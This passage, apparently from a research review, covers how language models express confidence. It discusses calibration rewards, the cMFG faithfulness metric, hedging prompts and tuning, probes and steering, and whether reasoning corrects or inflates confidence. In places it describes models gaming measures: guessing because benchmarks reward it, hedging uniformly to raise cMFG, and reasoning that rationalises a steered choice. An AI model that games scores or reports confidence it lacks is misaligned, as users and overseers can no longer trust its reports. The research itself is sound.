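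These studies don't show that training a model to report its confidence accurately must make its answers less accurate. RLCR lowered maths scores by 0.2 points in the tests by Damani and colleagues, 0.6 for Qwen3-8B in tests by Lee and Lee, and 7.4 for the Llama model. The size of the drop probably depends on the model and the training set-up. All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

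### Signs of underconfidence

A reward can also make a model too cautious. The Brier penalty treats overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but Tan and colleagues designed rewards that treat them differently. One gives a model that states confidence q a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is still a proper scoring rule, but if the model is right 70% of the time, stating 90% lowers its expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Under RLCR, which uses the Brier penalty, either would lower it by 0.04.

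As theory predicts, cautious rewards of this type generally produced less overconfident models than rewards that were lenient towards overconfidence. On BigMath, the cautious reward and the RLCR reward both gave good calibration. On medium DeepMath problems, however, accuracy was only 22.6% with the cautious reward, compared with 38.0% with RLCR. The cautious reward gives a model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, but it gives even less credit than RLCR for progress on hard questions.

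RL-ARC is also biased towards caution. If both penalties have a weight of λ and the model is right with probability p, the confidence that maximises the expected reward is p / (1 + λp(1 − p)), which is below p unless the outcome is certain. With λ = 1, a model that is right 60% of the time earns the highest expected reward by stating 48%. The bias may help when a model would otherwise be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it makes the model understate its confidence on questions like those it trained on.

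### Abstention in deployed models

Researchers have mostly studied confidence rewards in small open models. Evidence about deployed models comes mainly from whether they decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 makes far fewer false statements, especially when it reasons, but still makes some.

Accuracy scores can hide that kind of progress. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower. Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a developer who selects models by these scores will tend to choose models that guess.

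Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA. The prompt described the scoring, and the models abstained more often as the penalty for mistakes rose, but they were still too confident. With penalties equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for a mistake, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at the lower penalty, and fewer than 90% at the higher one.

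In a simple check, the model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy, but when the prompt included the scoring rule, it improved every model's score at every penalty. Repeated samples therefore contained information about uncertainty that the models were not using when they decided whether to answer.

### Where the number comes from

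These rewards all compare the model's stated confidence with the outcome, so a model can score well using any method that predicts the outcome, even one that doesn't consult its internal confidence.

RLCR's stated confidence was only slightly more useful than giving the same number for every question. The model answered 62.1% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and stating 62.1% every time would have given an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.235, compared with RLCR's 0.03 and 0.21. Outside maths, the Qwen2.5-7B model trained with RL-ARC had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have achieved by stating its average accuracy of 47.3% for every question.

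A model's stated confidence may come from visible clues even when it varies sensibly from question to question. In the HotpotQA experiment, a model could learn to state low confidence whenever the paragraphs it needs are missing. The separate classifier had no access to the answering model's probabilities or hidden states, yet it separated right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA almost as well as RLCR's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.66 against 0.69). RLCR's lead was larger in other domains (0.68 against 0.58). This could be because the model draws on internal information, or because reinforcement learning taught it clues that generalise better.

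A model's stated confidence also can't always match both its accuracy and its internal confidence. Suppose a model repeats a common misconception in every sample. Its internal confidence, measured by agreement between samples, is 100%. If it learns during training that it usually fails on questions of this type, the RLCR reward will still push its stated confidence towards zero.

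## Whether stated confidence matches the model's internal confidence

Unlike rewards such as RLCR, comparing a model's stated confidence with its internal confidence doesn't require a developer to know which answers are right. Most research on this comparison uses a score called cMFG, which is easy to misread.

### How cMFG works

On Yona and colleagues' measure, an unhedged answer supported by 12 of 20 further samples has a decisiveness of 1 and a confidence of 0.6, so it scores 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. If the model had written "probably", and readers took that to mean a probability of 0.65, the answer would have scored 0.95.

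A plain average of these scores would favour models that are usually confident. A model with an average internal confidence of 0.9 would score 0.9 by sounding certain every time. The conditional mean faithful generation score (cMFG) avoids this by sorting answers into ten groups by internal confidence, averaging within each group, and averaging the ten results, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

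Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for wording that is unrelated to confidence. That is true of constant certainty, but not of every unrelated strategy. If a model uses the same decisiveness d for every answer, its expected cMFG is

1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

The score is 0.5 at d = 1 but 0.75 at d = 0.5. A model that attached "it's fifty-fifty" to everything would therefore score 0.75, even though its hedges would be uninformative. Scores between 0.5 and 0.75 may only mean that a model hedges more often.

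Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on PopQA, which asks about little-known people and works, and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored 0.52 to 0.57. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on PopQA. Even then, the models' decisiveness correlated only weakly with their confidence. They hedged some answers they gave consistently and didn't hedge some they gave inconsistently.

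### MetaFaith: better prompts

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measured cMFG for 16 models on ten datasets, then looked for prompts that would raise it. Simple requests to express uncertainty helped a little, and their exact wording hardly mattered. In the paper's own method, also called MetaFaith, another language model writes a longer system prompt from a template. The most successful version tells the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language.

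MetaFaith raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 over a prompt that doesn't mention uncertainty and by up to 0.24 over a simple request to hedge. The largest relative gain was 61%, and accuracy barely changed. Human judges preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

An ablation on PopQA separates the two parts of the prompt. The ranges cover prompts written by two different models.

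| Model | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Examples plus claim of self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

About two thirds of the improvement came from the hedging examples. None of the scores exceeds 0.75, so a model could have reached any of them by hedging everything equally. People may well prefer such answers to flat assertions, but that doesn't show that each hedge matches the model's confidence.

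Liu and colleagues also report that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can make wording less faithful. Two of the three methods they tried cut cMFG to between 0.10 and 0.29. These scores are suspiciously low, because cMFG can't fall below 0.2 if each answer makes one claim and all ten confidence groups contain answers. Some groups were probably empty and counted as zero, which would exaggerate the harm. The third method, fitting a temperature, raised cMFG in 8 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in 5.

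### Whether hedges have a stable meaning

A model's hedges could still be informative if it used them consistently but differently from people. For instance, it might use "perhaps" only when its confidence is 0.8. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they computed the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, again using agreement between samples. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

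Within a dataset, these averages predicted the confidence of new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied averages from one dataset to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different hedges were also close together, although confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1.

Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order on every dataset, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these models, the choice of hedge adds little information beyond whether the model hedged at all.

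Liu and Cohan then tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models. In all four, it brought the average confidences of different hedges closer together. Their spread, as a fraction of the mean, fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This supports the suspicion that such prompts raise cMFG partly by adding hedges that don't distinguish between levels of confidence.

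### Faithful uncertainty tuning

Eikema and colleagues train the model to choose its hedges. Their method, faithful uncertainty tuning, builds its own training data:

1. Sample ten answers to each question.
2. For each answer, compute the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. Convert this share to a phrase, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 or "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90.
4. Add the phrase to the answer. Either another language model works it into the sentence, or a template appends "It is possible."
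5. Fine-tune the model on the hedged answers.

The researchers used 5,654 PopQA questions and tested on others from the same set. These are the cMFG scores:

| Method | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Request to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Tuned, phrase at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Tuned, phrase within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

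The 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 with greedy decoding, 0.76 when sampling from its full distribution and 0.80 with top-p sampling at p = 0.7. It also scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, without training on either.

The model's score of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 that a constant fifty-fifty hedge would get, but the model varied its phrases. Assigning the same mix of phrases at random would have scored about 0.63, taking each phrase at the middle of its range. The difference of 0.15 is good evidence that the model's wording follows its confidence.

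The phrases themselves can mislead readers. The training data use "impossible" for agreement below 0.10, and the tuned model attached that word to 34% of its PopQA answers and "almost impossible" to another 20%. If ten samples name ten different directors, no name has support from the other samples, but that is no reason to rule any of them out. A reader who sees "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us" will take it as a confident denial, when it only reflects disagreement among the model's samples. The measure can't detect this misunderstanding because it treats the answer as a claim with very low decisiveness.

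Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points when the phrases were inside the sentence. In that test, an answer counts as right if it contains the correct name, even if the sentence calls that name impossible.

The tuned model was less faithful than the original on 94 of the 932 test questions. Eikema and colleagues found the largest drops in faithfulness where internal confidence was high. The original model sounds certain of nearly everything, so when both models have the same internal confidence in an answer, the tuned model can be less faithful only by sounding too cautious.

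### Rewriting the answer afterwards

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that edits a model's answers without changing the model. Three small language models, standing in for human readers, rate how confident an answer sounds. The pipeline takes their average rating as the perceived confidence and also records how closely they agree. It corrects the average using questions with known answers, looks up five hedging phrases that sound about as confident as the corrected value, and has another model rewrite the answer with them. It can also start from token probabilities or from agreement between 20 samples.

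The researchers tested five open models. Starting from agreement between samples worked best. It reduced ECE in the final text by 50% on MMLU, 59% on SQuAD 2.0 (questions about supplied passages) and 45% on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions). Looking up phrases also worked better than giving the rewriting model the target distribution and letting it choose the wording.

Yeh and colleagues report improvements of up to 66% in "faithfulness", but their measure compares an answer's wording with whether the answer is right, so it is closer to a measure of calibration. It estimates how much readers would have to change their minds on learning the truth, and gives that change more weight when readers agree. This rewards excessive caution. When readers largely agree, the expected score is best if the perceived odds equal the square root of the true odds. For example, an answer with a 90%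 chance of being right (odds of 9 to 1) scores best if it sounds 75% likely (3 to 1). Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't have this bias, so the ECE results are more trustworthy.

Like RLCR, this kind of rewriting can make the confidence stated in the text differ more from the model's internal confidence. If all 20 samples agree on an answer, but such answers are right only 70% of the time, the pipeline should make the answer sound 70% likely, which lowers the score on Yona and colleagues' measure from 1 to 0.7. Without the correction step, the wording would match the level of agreement between samples.

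### Two directions inside the network

A model may have a useful internal estimate of its accuracy and still fail to report it. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for both this estimate and the model's stated confidence in the hidden states of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states.

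In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, one probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the share of correct attempts at a question. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means the directions are at right angles.

Random directions in such a large space are usually almost orthogonal too, so the two overlap about as little as random directions do. Miao and Ungar got the same result when they compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets. This would explain why stated confidence is such a poor guide to accuracy, though two orthogonal probes can still give correlated readings if the numbers they use vary together.

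The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar used a different method to compute the confidence and accuracy directions, subtracting the average hidden state for low values from the average for high values. The similarity between the directions rose to 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating. When it asked for a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the directions were partly opposed. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their evidence doesn't show that written reasoning caused the change. Their prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they take the hidden states before the model has written either, so the request to do both tasks must have caused it.

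Their correction has two steps:

1. A probe reads the hidden state before the model answers and estimates its chance of being right.
2. In a separate run, the model only rates its confidence, while the researchers add a steering vector to its hidden states. The vector is the average difference between states in which the model gives high and low ratings. Its strength varies by question, so that the rating should match the probe's estimate.

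On MATH, a set of competition problems, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B. The reduction factors are 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4, although the paper gives the range as 4 to 7. Each rating is an average over 50 steered runs, so a single rating could be much less accurate. The comparison also omits the simpler option of printing the probe's estimate directly.

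The steering results show that researchers can control the stated number. They don't show that a model consults its internal confidence when left alone.

### Evidence that models act on their confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models use internal confidence when deciding to abstain. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into a multiple-choice test and recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to its chosen option, after calibrating it with a temperature. They then asked the questions again with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time and got 69.1% of the questions it answered right, compared with 63.7% on the full set.

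The model's earlier confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, and a 10-percentage-point rise in confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the first setting and 53.7% at the second, as one would expect if it was less sure of the extra answers.

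The steering results could have another explanation. Kumaran and colleagues built the steering vector by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining (the fifth option) with questions where the preference was weak. The vector may therefore encode a direct tendency to choose or avoid the fifth option, as well as any general sense of confidence.

These results are compatible with those of Miao and Ungar, because a network can use one internal signal to decide whether to answer and another to produce its stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict abstention even after they accounted for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Neither measure seems to capture all the internal information that affects the model's behaviour.

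### Reasoning models

Long reasoning makes internal confidence harder to define, because a model can be sure of one step and unsure of the next. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the wording of each step against three estimates of internal confidence:

- A running average of token probabilities that uses hidden states to decide how much each token counts.
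- The sharpness of the next-token distribution.
- Agreement between the original step and ten new continuations from the same point.

They summarised the results with a variant of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence the model uses, which avoids empty groups. Across five datasets, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model QwQ averaged 0.73, 0.76 and 0.67 on the three estimates. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.77, 0.78 and 0.66.

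These averages obscure a large disagreement between the estimates of internal confidence. Over whole reasoning texts, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the sharpness of the distribution but only 0.10 with agreement between continuations. A researcher could therefore conclude that the same text expresses the model's confidence fairly well or hardly at all, depending on the estimate. The sharpness estimate also has an arbitrary scale. Gani and colleagues divide the average surprisal of the top candidate tokens by 8 and cap the result at 1, so a value of 0.8 can't be read as an 80% probability.

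To isolate the effect of reasoning training, they compared two instruction-tuned models with versions fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, using the estimate based on hidden states.

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| The same, with reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
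| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| The same, with reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The trained versions used far more phrases of hesitation and self-correction, but their internal confidence didn't fall. They seem to have copied DeepSeek-R1's cautious style without the internal uncertainty behind it. The match between stated and internal confidence also worsened on competition maths, though by less.

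This evidence covers only two small models and supervised training on another model's reasoning, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do. Further training can also improve the match between stated and internal confidence. Qwen3 8B, which already had reasoning training, scored 0.55 for this match on a set of expert-level questions, while the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79. The distilled version sounded more certain and had less internal confidence, which brought its stated and internal confidence closer together.

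The MetaFaith prompt that had worked best on ordinary models raised accuracy but left the average match between stated and internal confidence almost unchanged under all three estimates.

### An attainable goal and its limits

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that developers should aim for faithful confidence because they can't expect to eliminate errors. Confidence signals don't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. In their simulation, a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 would have to discard 52% of its correct answers to reduce errors to 5% of the answers it gives. At an AUROC of 0.85, near the top of the range they found for factual questions, it would lose about 28%. They propose that the model give the answers it would otherwise withhold, with suitable hedges, and that researchers reserve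 the word "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence.

They consider this more attainable than full truthfulness because the target is inside the model. To report a confidence of 0.6, a model needs to detect that value and choose matching words, but it doesn't need to know whether the answer is true. A program can already do a version of this by drawing 20 samples, counting how many agree and adding a phrase that expresses the result. Eikema and colleagues show that a model can learn to do part of this in a single response. However, the argument depends on the model having one internal confidence to report, and the disagreement between estimates in reasoning models casts doubt on that.

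A model might also learn to imitate honest uncertainty. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question mentions someone obscure. Such a model could get a good cMFG score, because its sampled answers to obscure questions usually agree less. A stronger test would change the model's internal confidence while keeping the question fixed, as Kumaran and colleagues did for abstention, and check whether the wording changes too.

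The most serious objection is that a faithful report of a wrong belief still misleads. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, giving the same answer to each question every time it is sampled, and 85 of the answers are right. Faithful wording presents all 100 as certain, so the reader gets 15 false answers with no warning. The reader will probably take "certain" to mean that the answer is correct, when it means only that the model would give the same answer again. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only better knowledge can remove them.

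Besides improving the model's knowledge, developers could calibrate its stated confidence. The model would then present all 100 answers as 85% likely, which would warn the reader that some were wrong without identifying the 15 wrong ones. If the model's internal confidence is itself calibrated, wording that matches it faithfully will be calibrated too and give the same warning. Base models that answer directly often have calibrated internal confidence, but many chat models don't. Yona and colleagues list preserving calibration through later training as an unsolved problem. Until developers solve it, teaching an overconfident model to report its internal confidence faithfully will make its stated confidence too high as well.

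## How confidence before and during reasoning shapes the answer

A model's internal confidence can change while it reasons. The model may lean towards one answer before writing anything, switch halfway through and finish almost certain. A method that measures confidence at the end can therefore get a very different value from one that measures it at the start. The starting confidence can also influence the reasoning the model writes.

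### From question to reasoning to answer

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the process into two stages. The model writes reasoning R in response to a question Q, then gives an answer A in response to both:

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

The study examines whether an answer the model already favours affects both stages. It measures this prior belief by skipping the reasoning, taking the average log probability per token of each answer option, and applying a softmax across the options. The entropy of the result, divided by its maximum, shows how strong the belief is, with lower values meaning a stronger belief. With five options, probabilities of 96%, 1%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.14, while probabilities of 30%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 10% give 0.93.

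Four stronger language models then read the reasoning and vote on which option it supports. This lets the researchers separate errors in the reasoning from failures to follow it.

One study tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on five multiple-choice datasets. Reasoning helped most with arithmetic word problems, where it raised accuracy from 24.4% to 52.8% for OLMo 2 and from 21.7% to 34.3% for Mistral. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, Mistral's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.0%.

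Wan and colleagues think that a prior belief can influence the reasoning more on common-sense questions. OLMo 2 fits this explanation poorly, because it gained 14 points on CommonsenseQA. They point out that its prior beliefs were weaker than Mistral's.

### Strong beliefs and one-sided reasoning

The most detailed analysis covers Mistral on CommonsenseQA. When its prior belief was strong, Mistral wrote shorter reasoning that concentrated on one answer, usually the one it had favoured from the start, and gave fewer reasons to reject the others. Reasoning therefore rarely corrected the model when it started out confident in a wrong answer. When its prior belief was weak, its final answer more often differed from the one its reasoning supported.

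Wan and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to seek and interpret evidence in favour of what they already believe. But easy questions could produce the same pattern, since an obvious answer leads to both a strong belief and a short explanation. Their correlations also use averages over groups of questions with similar entropy, which removes much of the variation between questions, so the relationship may be much weaker for individual questions.

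Researchers can change the answer a model favours inside the network to test whether that preference affects its final answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), adding a "yes" direction to a Gemma 2 model's hidden states flipped its answer to a sports question. The new reasoning relied on the false premise that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes read a model's decision about whether to call an external tool from its hidden states before the reasoning began. Steering those states changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often rationalised the new choice.

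This is better evidence that an early inclination can shape reasoning. However, the steering in the Gemma experiment continued while the model wrote, so it may have changed the reasoning directly rather than through an earlier choice.

### Answering from another model's reasoning

Wan and colleagues also had one model answer questions using reasoning another model had written. They kept only questions where the reasoning contradicted the answering model's prior belief and contained enough information to determine the answer. The table shows how often the answering model followed that reasoning.

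| Dataset | Reasoning by | Answer by | Strong belief | Medium | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral | OLMo 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo 2 | Mistral | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| SocialIQA | Mistral | OLMo 2 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| SocialIQA | OLMo 2 | Mistral | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

This seems to conflict with the previous finding. Models departed from their own reasoning more often when their beliefs were weak, but from another model's reasoning more often when their beliefs were strong. The selection of questions can explain the difference. A model's own reasoning seldom contradicts a strong belief, so few questions test which of the two the model follows.

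Suppose OLMo 2's own reasoning contradicts its belief on 5% of the questions where that belief is strong and 40% of those where it is weak. If the model always follows reasoning that agrees with its belief, and follows contradicting reasoning at the rates in the table's top row, its answers differ from its reasoning on 2.5% of the strong-belief questions and 9% of the weak-belief ones. Reasoning that starts from a weak belief may also be less conclusive, which would make it harder for the model to follow.

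A well-founded belief should be harder to change, so a model that resists contrary reasoning isn't necessarily biased. If the reasoning supplies evidence that favours the other answer by 4 to 1, Bayes' rule lowers a confidence of 95% in the original answer to 83%, which isn't enough to change the answer, but it lowers a confidence of 60% to 27%, which is. Reasoning from a 7-billion-parameter model can also be wrong, and then it is better to ignore it.

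The three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each wrote one round of reasoning about a multiple-choice question. Wan and colleagues say that this leaves out the repeated changes of approach seen in reasoning models.

### Separating bias from a well-founded belief

A Bayesian reasoner can't predict the direction of its own next update. If it expected to be more confident after thinking, it should already be more confident now. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this principle into a test by fitting a line to many questions:

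change in belief = M × prior belief + constant

The slope M should be zero. A positive slope means the belief tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. At M = 0.1, two beliefs that start 50 percentage points apart will be 55 points apart on average after one step of reasoning.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept research papers. Another language model rated the belief expressed in the text. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and topic. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072.

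Random errors in the ratings can't explain these results, because an initial rating that is too high by chance makes the next change look too low, which pushes the slope down. Excessive caution at the start could explain them. If a model's initial rating is 70% when its evidence warrants 80%, moving to 80% is a correction. On forecasts, though, steeper slopes went with worse Brier scores, so the drift there was probably harmful. The same check can't be done for opinions, because they have no outcomes to compare with the ratings.

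### Evidence that reasoning corrects confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked models to choose one of ten confidence ranges after answering. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions built from the same 32-billion-parameter base models. The reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The printed results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical in every number, which is probably a copying error. Without Qwen3, the count is 27 of 30.)

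The researchers also cut the reasoning off at 11 evenly spaced points, from no reasoning to all of it, and asked the models for an answer and a confidence level at each point. On factual questions, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily with more reasoning in nearly every test, while the ordinary models showed no consistent improvement.

To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, they had GPT-4.1 edit the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, then asked the model for its confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

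| Reasoning available to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

After GPT-4.1 removed the alternatives from the reasoning, expected calibration error (ECE) was slightly worse than with no reasoning. Wan and colleagues also observed one-sided reasoning when prior beliefs were strong, so reasoning may improve calibration least when the model starts out most confident. Adding "Wait" to make the model reason longer didn't consistently improve calibration.

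In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) found a similar benefit when they tested the same distilled model on 270 questions. Allowing up to 500 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.56 to 0.80. On factual questions, it rose from 0.66 to 0.84 with 200 tokens, although accuracy barely changed. The model's confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the model remained overconfident, with average confidence in wrong answers still about 80%.

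A separate model that read only the reasoning could reconstruct similar confidence values. Podolak and Verma conclude that the stated number summarises the alternatives in the text, and that the model has no hidden estimate to report. The second conclusion goes too far, because their results show only that the model doesn't report a useful estimate without reasoning. The probes described in the previous section found such estimates inside other models.

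### Evidence that reasoning inflates confidence

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, also measured stated confidence but reached the opposite conclusion. They tested o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, and varied the amount of reasoning from low to high. More reasoning made the models more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong. Stated confidence in wrong answers was often above 85%.

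The rise in confidence on wrong answers could partly reflect which answers are still wrong after more reasoning. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers, five at 60% confidence and five at 95%. If extra reasoning corrects the five at 60%, average confidence in wrong answers rises from 77.5% to 95%, although the model hasn't become more confident about any remaining mistake.

In a follow-up test, models looked for flaws in the earlier reasoning before giving a new confidence estimate. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

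*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident with a larger thinking budget. But the models had to guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to a statement, which is different from how certain the models were of their own answers.

### Early commitment

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a mechanism for inflation:

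1. The model draws an initial hypothesis.
2. It writes reasoning conditioned on that hypothesis, which makes supporting text more likely.
3. It states a confidence that depends on how consistently the text supports the hypothesis.

In this account, longer reasoning raises confidence but can't change whether the hypothesis is right. If the hypothesis is right 60% of the time and confidence grows from 70% to 95%, overconfidence grows from 10 to 35 percentage points. This result follows almost directly from assuming that the model never revises its hypothesis, though Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models sometimes do.

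Their experiment doesn't support the mechanism well. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 47 trick questions under four instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches. Accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most reasoning, while average confidence, calculated from their other figures, rose only from 95% to 98%. The gap between accuracy and confidence therefore roughly halved, from 49 to 25 points.

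The reported ECE values, between 0.015 and 0.104, can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Also, only 42% of all responses, some of which came from a larger model, were usable, and uncertain responses may have been more likely to be excluded.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of commitment in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, forced an answer and recorded its probability. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned about maths problems, the largest jump in probability was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually took the model from uncertainty to its final answer. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

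Before the jump, the models sometimes favoured other answers and then dropped them. Afterwards, the probability stayed high even when the models went back to check the answer. This contradicts the idea that the initial hypothesis always decides the outcome. But Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5, so their results can't show how often a model commits to an answer before it starts to write.

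How early a model commits to an answer also depends on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, a probe could read the final answer from hidden states long before another model could identify it from the text. On the harder GPQA questions, the answer became identifiable from DeepSeek-R1's hidden states and from its text at about the same rate. This contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS.

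*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment by the answer the model eventually gives, so a model can commit to a wrong answer.

### When the reasoning already contains the answer

A model often writes its answer in its reasoning before giving it as the final answer. The repeated answer is easy to predict, so its tokens have high probability. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studied this effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

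They measured how well each confidence signal ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. These are results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on visual maths questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Answer probability | Agreement between ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 63.6% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.01 | 0.77 |

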